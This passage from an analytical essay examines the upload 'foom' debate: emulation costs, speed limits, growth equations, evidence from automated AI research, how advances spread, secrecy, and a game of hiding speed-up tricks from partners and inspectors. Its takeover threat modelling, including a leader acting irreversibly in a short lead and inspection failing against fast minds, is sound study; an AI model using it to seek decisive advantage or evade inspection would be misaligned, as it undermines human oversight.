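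Dividing the computing power needed to run an emulation by Carlsmith's figures shows how many times more an upload might need than a designed mind of the same ability.

| Cost of the emulation | If 10^13 is enough to think | If 10^15 is enough | If 10^17 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 (level 4) | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10^22 (level 5) | 1 billion | 10 million | 100,000 |
| 10^25 (level 6) | 1 trillion | 10 billion | 100 million |

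Five of the nine combinations give a gap of at least a million, but they are not equally likely. Carlsmith's lower figures assume that simple models of neurons capture what matters. If they do, an upload could probably use simple models too, and level 4 would be enough for both. A gap of a million requires fine biological detail to matter for copying a particular person but not for intelligence. This is possible, since some people at the Oxford workshop thought that only level 5 or below would preserve what makes a brain individual. Researchers might also need the detail only until they understood it, in which case the gap would shrink as uploads became more efficient.

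Even a large gap gives a faster mind only if the hardware can carry out the mind's steps faster, and extra processors don't speed up steps that each need the result of the one before. For example, simulating the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* at natural speed with the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes less than half a billion operations per second, leaving out the synapses. The V100, a $10,000 graphics chip that Carlsmith mentions, performs about 10^14 operations per second, enough for 250,000 times natural speed. But the model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so at that speed the chip would have to complete 2.5 billion steps per second, one after another, which is more than the number of clock cycles it has per second. If each step took a thousand cycles, the simulation would run at only about 150 times natural speed, and most of the chip would be idle.

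The same could happen to a designed mind. A neuron that fires 200 times a second can take at most 100 successive steps in half a second, so anything people do in that time must take few successive steps, with a great deal happening at once in each. Suppose a designed mind also needs 200 successive steps for each second of human thought, and its computer takes a microsecond per step because results have to travel between chips. It would then run at 5,000 times human speed, however many chips it had. If the computer had enough total processing power for ten million times human speed, its owner could run 2,000 copies of the mind at that slower speed. To make the mind faster, the designers would need a smaller machine or a way of thinking that takes fewer successive steps.

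Current language models write dozens of words per second, much faster than a person can type, but each word depends on the words before it. So a company that doubles its chips can serve about twice as many users, but usually can't make one answer appear twice as fast. Writing speed is also a poor measure of working speed, because a model may write thousands of words of reasoning, or wait for a program to run, before it finishes a task that a person does in a minute.

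### Brain emulation in 2026

Nobody has uploaded a person, a mouse or even a fly. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three parts: recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure and running the model. Mapping has improved the most. The cost of tracing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first map of a worm's nervous system, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

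The newest complete map covers the 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. According to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), a Chinese news report, the map took ten years, including 44 person-years of corrections by hand, and appeared in *Cell* on 3 September 2026.

No one has come close to mapping a whole human brain. The largest piece imaged in enough detail to see the synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. At $100 per neuron, a map of 100 billion neurons would cost $10 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 20 of the best electron microscopes would need about four years to scan a mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so scanning one in the same time would take about 48,000 microscopes.

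A map is also not enough to run a model, because it doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. Researchers need recordings of the living brain for that, and nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at the same time. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon Systems, working without such recordings, connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body. The company says this produced several kinds of behaviour. It based the brain model on earlier published work and had not released the new part, the link to the body. As Cuarto Poder explains, the map Eon used stops at the brain, so the company had to connect brain signals to ready-made patterns of movement. The model can't form long-term memories, because its connections never change. Eon plans to emulate a mouse, with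 70 million neurons, within two years.

Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model works like the original brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and three colleagues connected a worm's neural wiring to the simulated body of a fly. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the simulated fly walked very much like a real one. Because worms have no legs, the walking must have come from the training.

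Hobbyists produced many similar demonstrations in September 2026. Two days after the new map appeared, Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, used the AI model GPT-6 Astra to connect the map to a fly in the video game Minecraft. This was quick, but there is no record of how long he would have needed without the AI. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most lacked a full loop from the senses to movement. The fly in his title, which appeared to play a music game, had trained on a single song and hardly used its eyes.

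### Which piece arrives last

The speed of the first uploads depends partly on which requirement is met last. Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that the main obstacles would be computing power and the money for large scanning centres. Past simulations of brain tissue had mostly run a hundred to a thousand times slower than real tissue, because researchers chose the largest model their computers could manage. Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations to run close to human speed. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, there is no hardware overhang, so Yudkowsky's upload race would not start explosively.

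The evidence since then suggests that knowledge of the brain may come last. The clearest case is the worm, whose wiring has been public since 1986 and whose 302 neurons a cheap computer can easily simulate. Yet Stephen Larson of OpenWorm, a project to build a digital worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. Zanichelli and colleagues find that a lack of data holds back models of every animal they studied. If the same is true of people, computers will keep improving while neuroscientists work, and the first working upload may have plenty of spare hardware.

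Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory and the connections between chips are now the main limits on simulating large brains. One of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips can do the arithmetic for a simple model of a mouse brain at natural speed, but the model needs four to seven times as much memory as the chip has. If a human neuron takes up as much memory as a mouse neuron, simulating a human brain would take the memory of 5,000 to 10,000 of these chips. An upload spread over that many chips could run at 10,000 times human speed only if its fastest signals had to travel no more than about 45 metres and the chips could get rid of the heat. Yudkowsky avoided both problems by assuming that nanocomputers would already exist.

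## What a lead in thinking speed is worth

In Yudkowsky's upload story, the leading team is one day ahead in one version and fifty minutes ahead in the other. Between teams of people, leads that short would make almost no difference. But an upload running at 10,000 times human speed can do 27 years of thinking in a day and nearly a year of thinking in fifty minutes. Whether that is enough to win depends on how much faster the uploads can make themselves in that time, and on how much of their work is thinking.

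### The two races in numbers

In the first race, the uploads get about a year of thought from the first hour, at 10,000 times human speed, and eleven years from the second, at 100,000 times. If they then stay at a million times, the other 22 hours give them about 2,500 years before the second team's uploads are healthy enough to do research. At their initial speed, the whole day would have given them only 27 years, so almost all the value of the lead comes from the speed-ups they achieve in the first two hours.

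In the second race, all the rivals already have uploads running at 10,000 times human speed. One state makes its uploads think 50% faster, and the others get the same improvement fifty minutes later. In those fifty minutes, each rival upload does about 11 months of work and each of the leader's does about 17. In Yudkowsky's telling (Hanson and Yudkowsky), the leader's uploads use the extra half-year to find "another couple of 50% improvements". When the rivals finally copy the first improvement, the leader is 2.25 times as fast as they are.

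The uploads couldn't keep improving at this rate for long. Two improvements per half-year means one for every three months of thought, which takes about 13 minutes at 10,000 times human speed. Each improvement would make the uploads 50% faster, so the next would take 9 minutes, the one after that 6, and the endless series would add up to 39 minutes. Every rival would therefore reach infinite speed before the fifty minutes were over, even without a head start. To prevent this, later improvements would have to take more thought than earlier ones, or the uploads would have to run into some physical limit. Yudkowsky was only illustrating how an advantage could compound, and he didn't say that the uploads would keep finding improvements at this rate.

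The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the same pattern in 1985. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord and published by Forethought, retells his example. Suppose computer speeds double every two years and machines take over the research behind the doubling. The first doubling takes two years. The machines are then twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite four years after the start.

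### When a lead grows and when it fades

One equation covers all of these cases. If S is the uploads' speed and t is time on the clock, then

dS/dt = g × S^n

Here g sets the overall pace, and n sets how strongly extra speed feeds back into further progress. The value of n depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. If every 50% improvement takes the same amount of thought, uploads that have become 50% faster find the next one in two-thirds of the time, and n is 2, as in Solomonoff's case. If each improvement takes 50% more thought than the last, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, so improvements arrive at equal intervals and n is 1. If the difficulty rises faster than that, n is below 1 and the intervals get longer.

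Yudkowsky's first race has an n of 1. The first tenfold gain takes about a year of thought and the second about ten years, but each takes one hour of clock time. When n is between 1 and 2, each improvement takes more thought than the last but less clock time. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly argues that progress in technology in general can accelerate even as improvements need more and more work, because more people work in parallel and share methods and results. So the common observation that new ideas are getting harder to find doesn't by itself rule out acceleration.

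Suppose two teams follow the same path, but one starts fifty minutes after the other. The table shows the ratio of the leader's speed to the follower's. In every column, a team becomes ten times as fast during its first hour.

| Time since the leader started | n = ½ | n = 1 | n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes (the follower starts) | 7.9 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| 60 minutes | 5.4 | 6.8 | 8.5 |
| 66 minutes | 4.6 | 6.8 | 76 |
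| 2 hours | 2.3 | 6.8 | no finite answer |
| 10 hours | 1.2 | 6.8 | no finite answer |

When n is 1, the ratio stays at e^(gL), where L is the lead, just as it does for factories that double at a steady rate. A fifty-minute lead makes the leader about seven times as fast for as long as the growth lasts. When n is 2, the ratio starts lower but increases rapidly, and the equation gives the leader infinite speed after 67 minutes. When n is ½, the leader stays fifty minutes ahead and the difference between the two speeds keeps growing, but the ratio falls almost to 1 within a day.

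Bostrom expressed the same idea more generally in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", how strongly it resists improvement. If uploads do all the work on themselves, optimization power is proportional to their speed. Then n is 1 if recalcitrance is constant, below 1 if it rises and above 1 if it falls. Bostrom's version also covers outside effort, such as a government investing heavily in a project once it looks promising.

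His equation is hard to test because intelligence has no agreed unit. Ord uses chess to show how much the choice of unit matters. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate as measured by Elo ratings, the usual scoring system. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Speed suits this model because it does have a natural unit. However, measuring only speed leaves out uploads that become better at thinking without becoming faster, and Yudkowsky expected his uploads to start working on that in the third hour.

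### Minimum cycle times and ceilings

In the model at n = 2, each improvement starts helping immediately. In practice, a team has to design, test and adopt an improvement before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He shows that however large the gain from each cycle, speed can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks toward zero, which he doubts it could. Some cycles in AI research, such as adjusting the software around a model, take seconds, but these probably run out of improvements quickly. Training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips can take decades.

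A minimum cycle time greatly reduces the value of a short lead. If a cycle takes a week, a team one day ahead of its rival is a full cycle ahead on only one day in seven, and level on the other six. If a cycle takes ten minutes, a fifty-minute lead is five cycles, and with a 50% speedup per cycle the leader is 7.6 times as fast. Yudkowsky's story therefore requires cycles that last minutes. This is plausible if the uploads only have to change their own software, but not if they have to build new computers.

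Ord expects an explosion to have several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human researchers. It then accelerates as machines take over more of the work and the cycles get shorter. When the cycles can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and finally levels off. A lead of a given length would be worth little in the first phase and most in the third, when g is highest.

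The levelling off matters as much as the growth, because a team that stops getting faster can be caught. If speed grew tenfold every hour, a one-day lead would in theory make the leader 10^24 times as fast as the follower, but signals inside a computer can't travel faster than light, so the uploads must stop speeding up long before that. If they start at 10,000 times human speed and can't exceed a million times, the leader reaches the limit after two hours and stays there for the other 22. When the follower's uploads start, the leader is 100 times as fast. An hour later it is ten times as fast, and after two hours the teams are equal.

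A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made this objection, pointing out that with an upper limit on speed, a half-hour head start only means reaching the limit half an hour earlier. He was right about speed, but the leader's uploads are still a day ahead, and at a million times human speed a day is 2,700 years of thought. This gap stays the same size as long as both teams run at the limit, but it shrinks relative to the total thinking each has done. After a month, the leader's uploads have done only about 3% more thinking than the follower's. The leader therefore has perhaps a day or two in which its advantage is overwhelming, and in that time it would have to do something the follower couldn't later undo.

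The two teams may also face different limits. Ord lists several points where progress could stop, including the best possible silicon chip and the best possible neural network, both of which might be far below what physics allows. If the leader finds a better kind of computer and the follower doesn't, the follower won't catch up just by waiting.

### Why the order of the inventions matters

Yudkowsky's uploads can start at 10,000 times human speed only because of the hardware overhang. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy journal *Think*, explains how such an overhang could arise with artificial minds. In its scenario, computing power keeps growing while the software for general intelligence proves very difficult to create. Once someone solves that problem, the machines could quickly copy themselves until they outnumber people.

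Without the overhang, there is hardly a race. If the first uploads run at a hundredth of human speed, a one-day lead gives each one 14 minutes of thought, and it takes 100 of them to do the work of one person. If the computing power a given sum can buy then doubles every two years, the uploads reach human speed after 13 years and 10,000 times human speed after another 27. Everyone has decades to prepare, and if software no longer improves, a team one day ahead is only 0.1% faster than its rival.

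Hanson accepted that the order in which the technologies arrive matters. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he described a smooth transition in which scanning and brain modelling are ready well before computers are cheap enough. Uploads then replace human workers gradually as the cost of running them falls. If instead one group makes the last key modelling breakthrough when an upload already costs far less than a human wage, it could gain enormous wealth and use it as it liked. He and Yudkowsky therefore agreed about what an overhang could do, but disagreed about what the winners would do next. Hanson saw no reason for the winners to treat the technology as a war instead of a business.

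If an existing stock of nanocomputers is enough to win the race, as Yudkowsky told Hanson, a team has to decide how to use it. A machine that can run 10,000 uploads at human speed could instead run 100 uploads at 100 times human speed, or one at 10,000 times. Economists who model research usually assume that people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If a group's output grows with the square root of its size, the 10,000 uploads at human speed do as much useful research as 100 people whose work never overlaps. The 100 faster uploads do as much as 1,000 such people, and the single fastest upload does as much as 10,000.

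One mind working alone would miss a great deal, so a real team would choose something in between. But the example shows why speed is more valuable than numbers when a race lasts a day. The story also depends on uploads that can run that fast, and some hardware can run many copies without speeding any of them up. The economist Phil Trammell described this limit in a July 2026 report for the research group Epoch AI. Even after research is automated, according to the report's title, "parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity". *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites the report.

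A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, objected that hardware overhangs are one-off events and that the world has probably used up the existing one. The first claim is true. An overhang determines how fast uploads start and has no effect on n, but a single jump to 10,000 times human speed may be all the leader needs. The second claim is more convincing for today's AI systems, whose developers use almost every chip they can get, than for uploads, which may have to wait for neuroscience while computers keep improving.

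### Work that doesn't speed up with thought

The main objection to the upload race is that research isn't all thinking. Researchers also wait for materials to arrive, cells to grow and machines to finish their measurements. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether fast uploads would get results from the Large Hadron Collider any sooner. They could only do so by designing better experiments, because the particles would still collide at the same rate.

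Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, measures how much this matters. Amdahl was writing about programs that run partly on many processors and partly on one, but the same arithmetic applies to research. Let p be the share of research time that people spend thinking. If thinking becomes s times as fast and physical work becomes b times as fast, the research as a whole becomes

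1 / (p/s + (1 − p)/b)

times as fast. Suppose 90% of the time goes on thinking. Making the thinking a million times as fast removes nearly all of that 90%, but the other 10% takes as long as before, so the project finishes in a tenth of the time. The next table compares this with the effect of nanotechnology that makes physical work 1,000 times as fast.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking a million times as fast | Physical work 1,000 times as fast | Both |
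|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1 | 9,900 |
| 99% | 100 | 1.01 | 91,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1.001 | 500,000 |

Speeding up only thinking or only laboratory work leaves the other as a bottleneck. In the 90% row, fast minds alone make research ten times as fast and fast laboratories alone make it 11% faster, but together they make it 9,900 times as fast. A one-day lead is then worth 27 years of ordinary research, compared with ten days with fast minds alone. This is the best reason to tell the two halves of Yudkowsky's story together.

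The table probably underestimates fast minds in one respect, because it assumes that researchers keep working in the same way. A team with centuries to think between experiments would plan each one more carefully, get more out of old data and replace some experiments with simulations. It might need a tenth as many experiments to reach the same result, which would raise its gain in the 90% row from 10 to 100. It would still need some experiments, because existing data doesn't contain every fact, and thinking for longer won't show an upload that it has guessed wrong about how a new material behaves.

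How much this slows the race depends on what the uploads are trying to improve. In Yudkowsky's first two hours, they work on their own software, and their experiments are mostly tests of altered minds, which speed up as the minds do. Even so, checking that an altered upload stays sane for ten subjective years takes nearly nine hours at 10,000 times human speed, and five minutes at a million times. A team that goes from one speed to the other in two hours would have to skip its longest safety tests just when its uploads are least reliable. A more cautious team that ran those tests in full could lose a one-day lead.

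Weapons and surveillance systems involve much more physical work. A leader with fast uploads but only ordinary factories and laboratories might do centuries of thinking in a day but produce mainly very good plans. Yudkowsky's order of events avoids this problem because nanotechnology comes first. But the physical gain of 1,000 is only an assumption, and the doubts about nanofactories apply to it too.

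### What AI research shows so far

Nobody has made an upload, but AI companies now use AI systems for part of the work of building better AI systems. This gives some evidence about how large n might be when minds work on improving other minds.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI could do all the work at an AI company. They assume the company gets no new chips, so their case is close to Yudkowsky's fixed stock of nanocomputers. Soon after automation, the company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. When these researchers find software that does the same job with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Progress then accelerates only if the next halving takes less than twice as much research effort as the last.

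They compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to get the same results halved about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than the research effort has grown, which corresponds to an n above 1. AI systems might then become far more capable within months on the same chips.

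Eth and Davidson also discuss two obstacles that resemble the physical work in Amdahl's law. New ideas need testing, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many tests can run at once. Training each new system can also take months. They answer that better software also lets tests and training runs use less computing power, so these delays could keep shrinking. The delays have shrunk in the past, but the number of chips was also growing very quickly then. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* extends the model with estimates of the initial jump in speed, the distance to the limits of software, and the losses from having many researchers work in parallel. Yudkowsky's race depends on the same three quantities.

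*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is more doubtful. People define "recursive self-improvement" very differently, as two of the paper's nine economists explain in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (METR, 2026), so the paper examines "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that keeps speeding up without additional people or chips. This happens if a 1% gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms makes new gains arrive more than 1% faster. In the upload model, this means that n is above 1.

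They estimate the strength of this loop by multiplying three numbers. One is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this ratio is about 1. Another is how much an AI system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rises as algorithms improve. They put this at about 6.5. The last is how much each extra point on the index adds to research effort, which nobody has measured well. For the product to exceed 1, each point would have to add at least about 15%.

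To see whether it does, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. When Anthropic released its first coding agent in early 2025, the benefit was close to zero. Its models have since gained about 16 points, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At an average of 15% per point, the engineers would be about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a separate METR survey reported that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, which would be 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

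This calculation offers limited reassurance because it is sensitive to the first of the three numbers, the rate at which algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list a more recent estimate of tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7% per point. The engineers' fourfold estimate would then meet it, but the lower METR figures still would not. Research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The data don't yet settle whether AI research meets the threshold, though Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to keep increasing.

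More direct evidence about what the systems can do is also mixed. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models usually beat people at well-defined optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. Yudkowsky's uploads would need to be able to debug, because their first task is to find out what is wrong with themselves.

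If AI improves only some parts of the work, progress may come in short spurts. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, training a model takes two steps, each of which accounts for half of the total cost. If AI makes one step free, training becomes twice as efficient and then improves no further until AI can help with the other step. Some steps also have their own limits. For example, a chip program that already runs at half of its theoretical maximum speed can at most double in speed.

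Computing power may be the most serious bottleneck. In 2024, about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power went to the final training of its models, and most of the rest went to experiments. If an automated researcher needs as many chips for its experiments as a human one does, a million of them will spend most of their time waiting for chips. Economists' estimates of how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips are inconclusive. There is also evidence that many improvements to algorithms help mainly with larger models, so a company with a fixed number of chips might run out of useful ones.

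Uploads would avoid some of these problems. They would have a person's judgement from the start, while Cunningham and colleagues think AI might speed up on tasks with easily checked answers and remain weaker at the rest. An upload also wouldn't need months of training, because the brain it copies has already learned. But AI researchers understand how to build and train their systems much better than anyone understands how to simplify a brain. So the evidence from AI is only a rough guide to n for uploads, and it doesn't support the assumption that n would be well above 1.

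A lead can become much more valuable even if n never exceeds 1. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, the world would get a decade of progress every year. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The leader's algorithms are about 1.3 times as efficient as its rival's. If both companies speed up tenfold and the lead is still three months, the leader's algorithms are about 16 times as efficient. The rival would need two and a half years to close that gap at today's pace.

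## Whether the leader's advances spread to others

The figures so far are calculated as if a follower had to make every advance itself. In practice, rivals read each other's papers, buy each other's products, hire each other's engineers and steal each other's files. Hanson expected this to stop any group from getting far ahead, even in a world of uploads. But most of these ways of copying take people days or months, and a fast upload can do a lot in that time.

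### How long copying takes

The delays in this table are rough guesses for organisations run by ordinary people. The last column shows how much time an upload running at 10,000 times human speed would experience during each delay.

| How the advance spreads | What it needs | Delay | Time for the upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | A way into the leader's computers | 1 hour | 1.1 years |
| Publication | A leader who wants to publish | 1 day | 27 years |
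| Trade | A leader who sells the results of its work | 1 week | 190 years |
| Staff who move | People who know the method and are free to leave | 1 month | 820 years |
| Licensing | A contract, and courts to enforce it | 3 months | 2,500 years |
| Copying from a product | A product that reveals how it works | 6 months | 5,000 years |

These delays shrink if the rivals have fast uploads too. At 10,000 times human speed, uploads could do six months of work taking a product apart in 26 minutes. In Yudkowsky's fifty-minute race, every state has such uploads and the lead is about eleven months of subjective time, so copying an improvement might be about as hard as it is for companies today. In his one-day race, only the leader has healthy uploads, and everyone else has to copy at human speed.

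Theft is the only route that clearly works within a day, and only if the file is small enough. If an upload takes up a petabyte (a million gigabytes), sending it over a connection of ten gigabits per second takes about nine days. A gigabyte of improved software takes less than a second, but it only helps someone who can quickly put it to use.

Competitors may learn very little by hiring the leader's staff. Once uploads do most of the research, few people know the latest methods, and an upload can't join a competitor unless somebody takes a copy of it out of the building.

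### Hanson's case for small leads

In *Engelbart as UberTool?*, Hanson (2008) asked what odds Engelbart's team ever had of taking over the world. Two days later, he wrote that it hadn't come close because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He still held this view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he described most innovation as lots of little things. If he is right, a leader would struggle to make all the necessary improvements alone.

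In "Emulations Go Foom", a post from 22 November 2008, Hanson applied this to uploads. The sole right to make uploads that cost less than human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars, but no investor would risk a trillion on a 1% chance of getting it. Once that chance cost less than a billion, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within ten years, and the others would learn from their mistakes. News of even a very expensive success would attract enormous investment. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted that the lead project could be much more than a year ahead.

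The leader would then have to make its upload cheaper, mostly through many small savings, and persuade customers and regulators to accept it, which might take months or years. Another team might be the first to sell uploads, and a third the first to make them very cheaply. Hanson thought the winners could become extremely rich, and that a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but he didn't expect anyone to take over the world.

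He makes his historical argument in *Outside View of Singularity*, a June 2008 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argues that early adopters have gained less from each successive great change in how fast the economy grows. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but didn't gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, though Western Europe gained a lot relative to everyone else.

Hanson suggested three causes. People had become better at sharing information, so an idea could spread without its inventors displacing everybody else. They had come to depend on one another over larger areas, which made it harder for a small group to push the others aside. The economy also doubled in fewer generations each time, which left less time for inequality to build up.

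The argument about generations doesn't apply to uploads. If a generation is 25 years, the economy took about 10,000 generations to double under foraging, 36 under farming and less than one under industry. Uploads would reverse this trend. If copying an upload takes an hour, an economy that doubles every month would go through about 730 generations per doubling. Hanson accepted that this cause was sensitive to generation times but considered the other two robust.

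A reader of the post doubted that information would keep spreading so easily. Farming and industrial methods are hard to hide, he wrote, but the owner of an AI can keep its code on a server where nobody else can study it. Even Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that strong security would presumably prevent bootleg copies of machine minds. Hanson could answer that knowledge of how to make such minds would leak even if copies of them didn't.

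Hanson also expected the world economy to double every week to month after the transition. At one doubling a month, the economy would grow by a factor of 4,096 in a year, so a year's lead would be large. His position makes sense only if the fast growth comes later. He estimated that if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would begin to double annually within three years and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. While the economy takes a year or more to double, a year's lead is at most a factor of two. By the time the economy grows by a factor of thousands in a year, many groups should have uploads. This answer is reasonable, but it assumes that the leader joins the world economy instead of growing on its own.

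### Why a leader might keep its uploads to itself

In "AI Go Foom", Hanson summarised for Yudkowsky the view he was arguing against. On this view, a machine can change more of itself than a person can, so its intelligence may grow faster, and the system with the faster growth rate eventually wins "no matter what its initial disadvantage". Yudkowsky restated this in terms of a feedback threshold. Under either version, a single system wins only if the fast growth stays within it, because rivals that can copy whatever makes it fast will grow at the same rate.

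Carl Shulman, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thought an upload project could keep its advantage. He pointed out that companies often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and armed forces keep them much longer. He wrote that the Manhattan Project failed to hide its work from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported communism, but that it hid its work better from the Nazis. Hanson replied that some secrets do last, but that human projects leak far more than early humans leaked to chimpanzees. He and Shulman disagreed mainly about what a project could do with a few months, and hardly at all about how long secrets last.

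In "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", posted the same day as Hanson's essay, Shulman began with the moment when running an upload of an engineer becomes cheaper than hiring one. From then on, the project needs computers more than it needs people. He called the accumulated research s, the hardware h, and the number of uploaded researchers that one unit of hardware can run e, which depends on s. Research then accumulates at the rate

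ds/dt = h × e(s)

If e rises in proportion to s, the stock of research doubles at regular intervals. Ten times as much hardware cuts those intervals to a tenth, so a doubling that took a year would take about five weeks. Shulman expected such an increase in hardware to cause an immediate explosion. The equation gives a milder result, since the doubling time falls once and then stays constant. Still, a rival without uploads would fall behind very quickly.

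A government could supply the extra hardware by handing over a large share of the country's server farms. Millions of copies of the best engineers could then replace a staff of thousands. If 5 million copies replace 5,000 people and output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, research becomes about 32 times as fast, or more if the copies also think faster than people.

Hanson assumed the leader would sell uploads as soon as it could make a profit. Shulman thought the leader would do better to wait, because once other people had the uploads, it couldn't rely on patents or copyright to protect its monopoly. It could raise money by selling what its uploads made, such as books, music and computer games, without revealing who made them. It could also make secret deals with a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who control a lot of computers.

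Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. An upload doing research for its owner can't earn money from customers at the same time, so the real cost of the research is the income the owner gives up. If an upload costs $1 an hour to run and customers will pay $50, each hour of research costs the owner $50, the same as a customer would pay.

This is correct as long as enough customers will pay $50 an hour. A leader with millions of uploads would soon run out of such customers, and once one more upload would earn only $2 an hour, using it for research would cost the leader only $2 an hour in lost income. Hanson's own forecast makes this more likely, because if customers need months or years to accept uploads, the uploads will have little to do except research. Rivals could rent uploads for research too, but only if the leader were willing to help its competitors.

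The economist James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow all the money it needed. Shulman answered that this works only if lenders trust the courts to make borrowers repay them. A rival also can't buy a method that is still secret, or computers the leader has already bought. If the leader controls 90% of the available computers when its secret gets out, all its rivals together can run only a ninth as many uploads.

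Shulman doubted that the project would stay private. He expected any American or Chinese president who understood the issues to nationalise it, which would probably end sales, licensing and publication. Hanson, who thought of uploads as a business, objected that people who assume they are in a total war tend to cause one.

Yudkowsky joked in reply that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." A "foom" is a very rapid takeoff in intelligence, and much of the dispute depends on how rapid it would be. If uploads take years to improve, their owners have to pay for computers and staff in the meantime, and selling is the obvious way to raise the money. There is no time to arrange sales if the uploads improve within days. Hanson's case is therefore strong for the slow uploads in his own scenario but much weaker in Yudkowsky's scenario, where uploads start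 on nanocomputers that have already been built.

### The partner who holds something back

A leader could decide to share everything anyway. Yudkowsky worried that one of its partners might secretly have a way to run uploads ten times as fast as the leader can.

Suppose groups A and B have each found a different trick that makes uploads run ten times as fast, and that the tricks can be combined. Each group can share its trick or hide it. The payoffs in the table are invented, on the assumption that both groups value being ahead.

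| Choices | Speed of A | Speed of B | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 100 | 100 | 3 | 3 |
| A hides, B shares | 100 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| A shares, B hides | 10 | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Both hide | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Sharing its trick doesn't slow A down, so if A only wants fast uploads, it has no reason to hide it. But if A wants to be faster than B, hiding is the better choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Miller expected the American and Chinese militaries to face a similar dilemma, in which both would prefer to slow down and make sure their uploads were safe, but each would gain by rushing.

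With more partners, the leader has to trust more people. If it has 24 partners and each has an independent 1% chance of hiding something, the chance that none of them does is 79%. If each has a 5% chance of hiding something, the chance that none does falls to 29%.

Repeated trade can make sharing stable. Suppose the groups find new tricks in every round, and a group that hides one gets 5 in that round but only 1 in each later round, because the other group stops sharing. Sharing is then the better choice if there is at least a 50% chance of another round each time. If the other group takes four rounds to notice, the chance has to be at least 84%. A tenfold trick is so dangerous because a group that can win outright in a day has no need for future trade.

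Inspection helps if it catches a hidden trick before the trick has been useful. If inspectors can then take away all the benefit, hiding is no longer worthwhile when they catch at least 40% of hidden tricks. If winning were worth 100 instead of 5, they would have to catch 97%.

Shulman preferred treaties backed by inspection to trusting the motives of the leading developer. In an upload race, though, human inspectors would be far too slow, since the fastest uploads would have millennia to work even between daily visits. The inspectors would have to be fast uploads running on the other side's computers, and even they might not find a trick that existed only in someone's mind.

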